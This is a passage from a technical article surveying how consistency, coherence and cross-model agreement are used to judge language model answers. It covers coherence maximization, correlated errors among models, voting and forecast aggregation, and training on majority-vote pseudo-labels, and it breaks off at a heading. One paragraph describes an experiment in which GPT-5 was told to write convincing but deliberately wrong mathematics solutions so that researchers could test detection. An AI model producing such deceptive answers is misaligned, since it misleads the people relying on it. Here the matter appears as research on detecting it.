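The sum measures mutual predictability. For each statement $x_i$, the program hides its label $y_i$, shows the model all the other statements with their labels, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true. Without this penalty, the search could mark every statement true, which would make each label easy to predict from the others. The weight $\alpha$, usually 20 to 50, balances the two parts.

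There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program searches step by step:

1. Label a few statements at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the existing labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the two statements and keep the one with the highest score.
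4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search accept some bad changes early on so that it does not get stuck. The search can also return to a statement later and correct its label.

Wen and colleagues tested the labels by giving them to Llama models as training data or as examples in the prompt. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of the same models given human or reference labels, and with contrast-consistent search:

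| Task | Human or reference labels | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% (reference) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (reference) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% (reference) | 79.7% | not tested |

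People were right only 60% of the time on the last task, so the method can find patterns that people miss. On Alpaca, the test answers were majority votes among four people, so the 68.0% score measures agreement with a majority. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average, it scored as well as one trained with those labels, though it did worse on mathematics and code.

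They compared these coherent labels with equally accurate labels that had randomly placed errors, and the coherent labels always gave better results. They suspect the coherent labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors may also fit that understanding, which would make them hard to detect by asking the same model.

The method can only find concepts that are already salient (prominent) in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. The method's labels matched this preference no better than chance. Anthropic adds that the method does not work with long inputs, because it has to fit many examples into the prompt.

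### A false set of answers that passes the checks

The following example shows what happens when a misconception is more salient than the truth. Take four statements about knuckle cracking, and require the first two to have opposite labels, the last two to have opposite labels, and the first and third to match:

| Statement | Truth | Misconception | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. | False | True | True |
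| Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis. | True | False | False |
| Giving up the habit lowers your risk of arthritis. | False | True | False |
| Giving up the habit does not lower your risk of arthritis. | True | False | True |
| Contradictions | None | None | At least one |
| Probability of each label, given the others | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Score with $\alpha = 50$ | −45 | −21 | About −240 |

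The probabilities are invented and describe a model whose corpus repeats the misconception more often than the correction. The rules reject 14 of the 16 ways to label the four statements, including the mixture, and leave only the truth and the complete misconception. Of these two, the model's probabilities favour the misconception. If 0.9 and 0.8 were swapped, they would favour the truth, but nothing in either set shows which case we are in.

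One outside fact would settle which set is true. If a medical trial showed that giving up the habit does not lower the risk, setting that label to match would leave only the true set. Consistency can extend one piece of reliable evidence to many related questions, but that evidence has to come from another source.

### Tests and a theoretical defence from 2026

The high score on TruthfulQA suggests that, for well-known misconceptions, the true answers often form the more coherent set. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that the benchmark's consistency rules may leak the correct labels. The rules grouped answers by whether they were true or false, so if one answer in a group was obviously false, the rules could force the correct label onto the others, even where the model was unsure.

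Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without reference answers, a user would not know when to stop. Much simpler techniques came close to the published results. They report that putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correct ones. These benchmarks may therefore be too easy to show what coherence adds. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that the techniques may fail where false human beliefs are consistent and salient.

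In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another, the methods judged whether political claims were factually correct, and nearly all of them produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their correctness. The methods were also about as confident on statements of political values, which have no factual answer, as on mathematics.

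These results support the objection of Farquhar and colleagues, with some limits. Canavan and colleagues used a method that repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples, which is similar to internal coherence maximization but takes less compute. They also did not test a popular falsehood that comes with a supporting story, like the one about knuckles.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) show in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* that one model can contain several coherent sets of answers. They used internal coherence maximization to infer how particular groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, would answer survey questions. A model given the inferred answers as examples predicted the groups' other opinions with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the examples came from the real survey. A group that shares a misconception would presumably also have a coherent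 set of answers, although misconceptions are different from opinions.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, defend coherence by arguing that the missing supervision is already in the pre-trained model, since a set of answers is coherent when the model gives it a high joint probability. They prove that, among methods that prefer easily compressed sets of answers, using a model close to the process that generated the data gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. However, the correct answers in this proof come from that same process, so if the process is people repeating a misconception, the guarantee is for matching the misconception.

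In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a very small model scored GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, some honest and others deliberately wrong but convincing. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more probable, and measuring this effect separated the two kinds much better. Qiu and colleagues conclude that being plausible across many related contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful". This seems too strong, because GPT-5 was told to make convincing errors, not to follow one false rule throughout, and models trained on a single false rule can easily predict its errors.

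### Checking neighbouring facts

A narrower use of consistency is to measure how firmly a model holds an answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. Perfect agreement among samples therefore did not mean that the model would keep its answer when given contrary claims.

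They then built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbours: questions about things the fact presupposes, implies or is associated with. For a question about who held a certain office, the neighbours might cover the same person's career. If the model answers the main question correctly with frequency $\hat p_0$ and its $m$ neighbours with frequencies $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$, the score is

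$$S = \hat p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Suppose a model always gets the main question right, and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The score is 0.77, although self-consistency on the main question is perfect.

Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35% of facts by this score, using only facts that the model had answered correctly in every sample. When the prompt included one misleading item from other agents, accuracy across four models was 81% to 88% on high-scoring facts and 71% to 77% on low-scoring facts. Answers with consistent neighbours resisted misleading context better, though many still changed. Part of the difference may reflect how familiar the subjects are, since a model is likely to know more about the neighbours of a well-known fact.

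Users cannot check whether an answer is true with this score, because calculating it requires the correct answers to the main question and all its neighbours. The tests also started only from correct answers, and a false answer with equally consistent false neighbours might resist correction just as well. Xu and colleagues developed a training method that teaches a model to give the same answer in many different contexts. For newly learned facts, it raised average accuracy under misleading context to 61%, compared with 33% for the best alternative. But they warn of a similar danger, that the method could also make incorrect information harder to correct with evidence.

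## Shared errors across different models

When a model from another company gives the same answer as the first model, the match is usually stronger evidence that the answer is correct than a repeated answer from the first model, because the second model has different parameters and partly different training data. But the gain is smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent. In a small check, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models shared some wrong answers, and larger studies show how common this is.

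### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers used only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

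| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The figures for Hugging Face are lower partly because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, matched more often than expected by chance.

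More accurate models had more similar errors. On Helm, a regression predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different developers are both wrong, they will choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to 74%. Sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face.

Shared errors could rise with accuracy even if better models do not reason more alike. Better models get the easier questions right, so the questions that two of them both miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a faulty reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error.

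Kim and colleagues describe a similar measure by Goel and colleagues (2025). Both measures account for the models' accuracy and treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement, but Goel's also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If two models choose the same wrong option, one with 95% probability and the other with 40%, this counts as a full match under Kim's measure and a partial match under Goel's. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike, so the result holds whether or not the measure uses the probabilities. The concern about harder questions applies to both measures.

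### Several models or several samples

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared a vote among different models with a vote among samples from the best one. The six models had similar accuracy, between 74% and 86.5%. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from one model. By the formula for the effective number of votes, three votes from different models are worth about 1.6 independent votes, compared with 1.2 for three samples from one model. The vote among different models was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 of Chen's divisions of the samples. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

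This advantage depends on the models being about equally good. Chen also formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models of unequal quality. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a difficult benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mixture, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

Gains can be larger in competition mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) sampled 12 solutions to each problem from Qwen3-235B, then chose among them using either Qwen's own most common answer (self-consistency) or the most common answer among four models from different developers. On 30 AIME problems from 2024, self-consistency got 11 right and the four-model vote got 17. None of the 12 samples solved any of the other 13 problems. On 674 olympiad problems, the four-model vote raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6%.

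Liu reports that mixed groups were still more accurate when the models were matched for accuracy, which suggests that the gain did not come simply from adding models that were better at mathematics. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. However, although the group's vote was more accurate, its agreement rate was less well calibrated than one model's.

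Liu's multiple-choice results are harder to trust. The four models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 46% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whereas Chen measured Sonnet 4.6 alone at 85%. A fault in the question format or the grading seems likely.

Suppose two models each answer 75% of four-option questions correctly, and they give the same answer to a question. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, that answer would be right with probability of about 96%. If instead their errors have a correlation of 0.4 and they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err, which is close to what Chen and Kim measured, the probability is about 89%. Agreement is still useful, but the risk of error is about three times as high as in the first case.

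Choosing models from different families (lines of related models) may help even less when two models check whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and these errors have correlation $r$, both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors, $r$, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both are wrong only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping $r$ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

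*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern with classifiers that read the activations of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared false acceptances rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model is therefore probably a better choice than one that is merely from a different family.

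### When every model fails

Chen also proves a limit on what any combination of models can achieve. Let $\beta$ be the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A vote returns one of the models' answers, and so does a router, a program that decides which model should answer. On these questions every available answer is wrong, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \beta$$

The limit does not apply to a system that writes a new answer of its own.

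Researchers usually report the correlation between pairs of models, but Chen proves that this cannot reveal $\beta$ for three or more models. Take three models and 100 two-way questions. Each model is wrong on 20 questions, and each pair is wrong together on 8. These facts fit both of the following cases:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all three get wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Questions exactly two get wrong | 0 | 24 |
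| Questions exactly one gets wrong | 36 | 12 |
| Correlation between each pair | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highest possible accuracy | 92% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 92% | 76% |

In case B the limit is higher, but the vote is less accurate than the individual models, which are each right 80% of the time. To predict how well a vote will work, we need to know how often most of the models fail together, and neither the correlation nor $\beta$ determines this.

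Chen measured $\beta$ with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models but increasingly too low for larger groups. Chen concludes that all the models fail some problems for a common reason.

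With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors may also have raised the measured rate. If the grader rejected some correct answers, a few problems may only appear to have defeated every model. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6% across all the problems tested, lower than the 98% Loo measured for a single answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500 and the 95% Liu reached by voting among samples from Qwen3-235B.

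Question format had a large effect on shared errors. Of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, none was missed by all 52 tested models. Chen then removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and had a panel of five models grade the written answers. Every model answered 10 of these questions (12.7%) incorrectly, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

Lucky guesses explain much of this difference. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is about one in three million. A $\beta$ near zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that any of the models knew the answers. $\beta$ also counts failures where the models gave different wrong answers, so a high value does not necessarily mean that a majority agreed on the same wrong answer.

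### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The models' average accuracy was 74.6%. The majority vote removed more than a third of the average model's errors and beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together is too strong. The vote lost to the best model partly because the weaker models' votes counted equally. But a user can choose the best model only if someone has already tested the models on questions with known answers.

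At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore does not show that the models had knowledge a better voting rule could recover, although Manrique and colleagues take it as a sign that the group knows the answers.

The 87% figure is better evidence of shared errors, but it may be partly inflated. If only one model misses a question, all the wrong votes on that question automatically go to the same option.

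The five questions that every model missed are not clear examples of a shared falsehood. Manrique and colleagues judged one to be ambiguous and another to concern a disputed doctrine. A third depended on a document that the prompt did not include. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none", but the models tended to choose a more specific option.

Models with similar accuracy gave similar answers, even when they came from different companies. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A user who picks the leading model from each of several companies may therefore get less varied answers than they expect.

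### Why different models share errors

The models may have learned from the same false or one-sided text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models and measured each option's popularity by Wikipedia page views. When the models were wrong, they tended to choose the more popular options. We would expect this if famous names appear more often in the training text, but page views don't measure how often a name appears there, only how often people read about it.

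Training on another model's output could also spread errors. Two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. One may have been trained on the other's output, or both may share a base model or training data, but we can't determine which from their answers alone.

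Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each. Some pairs of models reached an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared factual knowledge cannot explain this, because the strings contained no facts.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the result to tendencies built into the models. The scale already corrects for a general preference for one letter, so something in the strings must have influenced the models in similar ways. For example, they may have favored a letter that appeared in the string. The experiment separates shared facts from shared habits, but it does not show where the habits come from, and the models could have learned them from similar training text.

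Tempting wrong options may also cause shared errors, and removing the options is a good way to test this. On MATH problems, which have no options, the same researchers found that when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. A common slip in the working can therefore produce a shared error even when no option suggests it.

Faulty reference answers are the easiest cause to check, because experts can review the questions that most models miss. One of the hardest Colombian questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". None of these studies ran the training experiments needed to separate the effects of shared text from those of similar model designs, such as training the same design on different corpora.

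### The surprisingly popular method

The surprisingly popular method, which Prelec and colleagues tested on questions about state capitals, picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, so it can sometimes overturn an error that most voters share.

Suppose 100 people answer whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 65 say yes. The yes voters think the answer is obvious and predict that 85% will say yes. The 35 no voters know that it is Canberra, but they also know that many people make this mistake, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is

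$$0.65 \times 85\% + 0.35 \times 70\% \approx 80\%$$

"No" got 35% of the votes when people expected about 20%, so the method chooses "no".

This method works because the informed minority understands the majority's mistake. If almost nobody knows that Canberra is Australia's capital, 95% of people may give the wrong answer when the average prediction was that 90% would. The method will then choose the wrong answer, because it was more popular than predicted.

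Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried the method on five open-weight models, with 25 samples from each. They asked the models yes-or-no or true-or-false questions, and also what percentage of language models would give each answer. On BoolQ, a benchmark of factual questions, the method's accuracy for each model was within about 2 percentage points of that of a simple majority vote. No voting or weighting rule they tried was consistently more accurate than a single sample across the benchmarks. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct.

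On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, doing the opposite of what the method recommended was right 80% of the time. But this test used only 35 questions, and the benchmark's creators had selected questions that leading models got wrong. Almost any rule that relies on the models' answers will do badly on such questions, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do on ordinary ones.

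*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a version of the surprisingly popular method that doesn't need the models to predict each other's answers. It uses their answers to many questions to estimate how likely one model is to give each answer, given another model's answer. In a simulation of two-option questions, four models were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. A majority vote got 85.1% right and the surprisingly popular method got 79.9%. The simulated models were all better than chance and made independent errors, so the result shows how much accuracy the method can lose when there are no shared misconceptions to correct.

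### Weighted votes and learned corrections

A different remedy is to give better models more weight. Ai and colleagues prove that if errors are independent once we know the correct answer, the best weight for a model with accuracy $x$ on questions with $K$ options is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

A model that guesses at random has $x = 1/K$ and gets no weight. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one 90% model outvotes five 60% models.

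Ai and colleagues estimated these accuracies from how often the models agreed with one another, without using reference answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, weighting raised the accuracy of a four-model vote from 89.3% to 90.4%, while the best single model scored 91.0%. They also collected 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. On these, weighting raised accuracy from 17% to 25%, so the vote was still wrong on most of them. A model that shares popular misconceptions will also agree with others more often, so this method can overestimate its accuracy.

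Known answers to past questions can help more than another model's judgment in deciding when to overturn a majority. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of those. Letting another language model decide whether to overturn the majority lowered accuracy. He, Qiao and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on past debates with known answers, using signs such as whether the dissenter had offered new arguments. When the classifier changed the outcome by overturning a majority, it was right 81% of the time.

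### Combining forecasts

Models can also be useful in groups when they give probabilities instead of votes. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For $N$ forecasts with average $\bar p$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 - (\bar p-y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The right side cannot be negative, so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. If two models forecast 40% and 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.36 and 0.04, with an average of 0.20. The average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. Averaging helps even if the models' errors are correlated, as long as their forecasts differ. But the average forecast can still score worse than the best model, which scored 0.04 in this example.

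Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from a prediction market. Two programs used 160 questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model. On 94 later questions, all settled after the models' training data ended, both programs were more accurate than each individual model and every simple average. A simple weighted formula did about as well as a neural network.

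Douven also describes an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But the study used only 31 questions, so it could have missed a moderate difference. In contrast, when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues combined five models' yes-or-no answers to 100 forecasting questions, no method of combining them did better than chance.

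Even the learned combinations in Douven's study used outside information, namely past outcomes, to determine which models to trust. The language models were also substantially less accurate than the prediction market, even when Douven used the market's price from the date each model's training data ended.

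## Training a model on its own majority answers

The voting methods described so far select an answer without changing the model. Developers can also train a model to agree with its own majority answers, without using reference answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this in *TTRL* as test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the same questions it will later be tested on. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed nearly the same method at the same time in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and called it self-rewarded training. They mostly used separate questions for training and testing.

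Some models have become much better at mathematics by training on their own majority answers, but others have ended up giving the same wrong answer to a question almost every time.

### The training loop

1. Sample many responses to a question. Zuo and colleagues used 64.
2. Extract the final answers and take the modal answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give each response a *majority-vote reward*: 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if not.
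4. Compare each reward with the group's average, and change the parameters so that responses above the average become more probable and those below it less probable.
5. Repeat with the updated model, whose new samples produce new pseudo-labels.

For response $i$ with answer $a_i$, and pseudo-label $\hat a$, steps 3 and 4 calculate

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}(a_i = \hat a), \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. If 24 of 32 responses match the pseudo-label, each of them has $A_i = 0.25$ and each of the others has $A_i = -0.75$. If all 32 match, every $A_i$ is zero and the question no longer affects training.

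### How a false majority grows

Suppose that the correct answer to a question is 12, and that the model also gives two wrong answers, 18 and 9. For simplicity, let each round of training multiply the odds of the pseudo-label by 1.5, and let 18 win every vote:

| Rounds of training | 18 (wrong) | 12 (correct) | 9 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 29.2% | 20.8% |
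| 2 | 60.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 94.5% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

The agreement rate rises from 40% to 94.5%, although the model has learned nothing about the question.

Luck matters in the first rounds. With 64 samples, the correct answer, 12, has a better than one in four chance of winning the first vote, and a win would raise its probability to 45% and put it ahead. After the wrong answer, 18, has won two rounds, the chance that 12 wins the next vote is below one in a thousand.

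Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. On the problems where the model got worse or never did well, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training but almost none by the final third. Some decline was inevitable because they chose these problems for the model's poor final results, but many correct answers were winning votes at the start.

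### Gains in mathematics

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. The table shows the accuracy of single answers before and after training. AMC is another American mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode off.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% | 26.9% → 46.7% |
| AMC | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 57.8% → 69.1% |
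| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% |
| GPQA | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were smallest on GPQA, where wrong answers can scatter over only three options.

Training also made the majority vote more accurate. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that in Zuo's experiment, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. If training had only made each question's original majority answer more probable, the majority's accuracy would have stayed near 66.4%, so some wrong majorities must have become correct.

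Part of the gain in single-answer accuracy probably comes from the model learning to finish its responses within the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training, under a limit of 3,072. In one of Wilson's runs, which used reference answers, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Any reward given only to readable answers would encourage the model to finish. This explains less of the rise in majority accuracy, because a vote over 64 responses can still be correct when many of them are unreadable.

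### Correct rewards from wrong pseudo-labels

At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose that, of 64 sampled answers, 10 are the same wrong answer, 5 are correct, and 49 are other wrong answers that rarely repeat. The pseudo-label is wrong, but those 49 answers still get a reward of 0, as they would with the reference answer, so only 15 of the 64 rewards are wrong. The errors in this experiment were similarly scattered, since the most common answer at first made up only 16.6% of the model's answers.

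However, high reward accuracy does not mean that the model is learning to answer correctly. The model initially got about 13% of AIME answers right, so a rule that gave every sample a reward of 0 would be about 87% accurate, but the model would learn nothing from it. In the example, the only samples that become more probable are wrong, and the 5 correct ones become less probable. Lucky hits limit the damage from a wrong pseudo-label, but they do not explain how the correct answer could become more probable.

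### Why one label barely steers its own question

Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that the model's answers to a question change mainly because it trains on other questions. For each question, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the proposed change to the parameters. The update sums the gradients of all the questions in a batch.

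A model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one algebra problem also changes its responses to others. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the responses to that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In the batches of 64 to 128 questions that Wilson and colleagues measured, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in its responses.

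The worked example above, where 18 steadily displaced 12, left out this influence from other questions. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions that had both correct and incorrect samples. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the batch's majority-vote update would still make correct answers more probable on 82% of those 76. The other questions pushed each of them towards its correct answer almost exactly as strongly as they would have if training had used reference answers.

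Majority-vote training can therefore tolerate many false majorities, provided that their effects do not add up. Wilson and colleagues express this by splitting the majority-vote update $G_{\text{mv}}$ into a part along the update from reference answers, $G_{\text{ref}}$, and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{ref}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the correct update that is lost. Shrinkage slows learning but does not change its direction. The second part, $E_\perp$, is the *misdirection*, and its relative size is $R = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{ref}}\|$. With no shrinkage and $R = 0.25$, the update points 14 degrees away from the correct direction.

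Misdirection depends on how well the errors from different questions line up. Let $B$ be the number of questions in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ the share with a false majority. Let $s_e$ and $s_g$ be the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between pairs of each, where 0 means no shared direction. Then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

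Suppose that 40% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, that errors and correct gradients are equally large, and that $\rho_g = 0.02$. If the errors have no shared direction, they cancel as the batch grows, as scattered votes do, and the update is off by 14 degrees with 256 questions and by 3 degrees with 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the correct gradients, the update is off by 24 degrees with 256 questions and by 22 degrees with 10,000, because a larger batch does not cancel the errors' shared direction.

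### The gradient comparison on five models

To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed both kinds of update from the same responses. They compared directions with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two updates from reference answers differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions in half at random and used the agreement between the halves as a benchmark:

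| Model | Reference against reference | Majority vote against reference | Estimate for very large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column corrects for the noise from using a limited number of questions. The estimate is $X/\sqrt{YZ}$, where $X$ is the cosine between the two kinds of update, $Y$ is the cosine between two reference updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between two majority-vote updates. It can exceed 1 because of sampling error.

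The estimate is close to 1 on all five models, so the two kinds of reward push the parameters in nearly the same direction on average. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models, where the margins of error extend down to 0.92 and 0.94. The errors from false majorities are also about as unaligned as the gradients from random rewards.

### Random flips and flips by a rule

Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B. In one version, they flipped a share of the rewards at random, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. In the other, they flipped about the same share by a rule that applied to every question: the longest correct responses lost their reward, and the shortest incorrect ones gained one. The table gives the estimated cosine with the correct update for very large batches:

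| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The update kept the same direction even when 30% of the rewards were flipped at random, but it pointed slightly away from the correct direction when 30% were flipped by the rule. The experiments on pre-training with random and coherent errors showed a similar contrast.

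If each reward $r$ flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves the correct update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. At a 30% flip rate, the expected update points in the same direction but is 40% of its original size.

A low error rate does not guarantee that the update points in the right direction. The rule misdirected the update even though only 10% of the rewards were wrong, slightly more than the 7.5% that majority voting got wrong on the same responses. The update from an ordinary reward model, which scores responses by learned preferences, also deviated slightly from the correct direction (cosine 0.982). Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the reward model favouring the same kinds of response on every question.

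### The limits of the match

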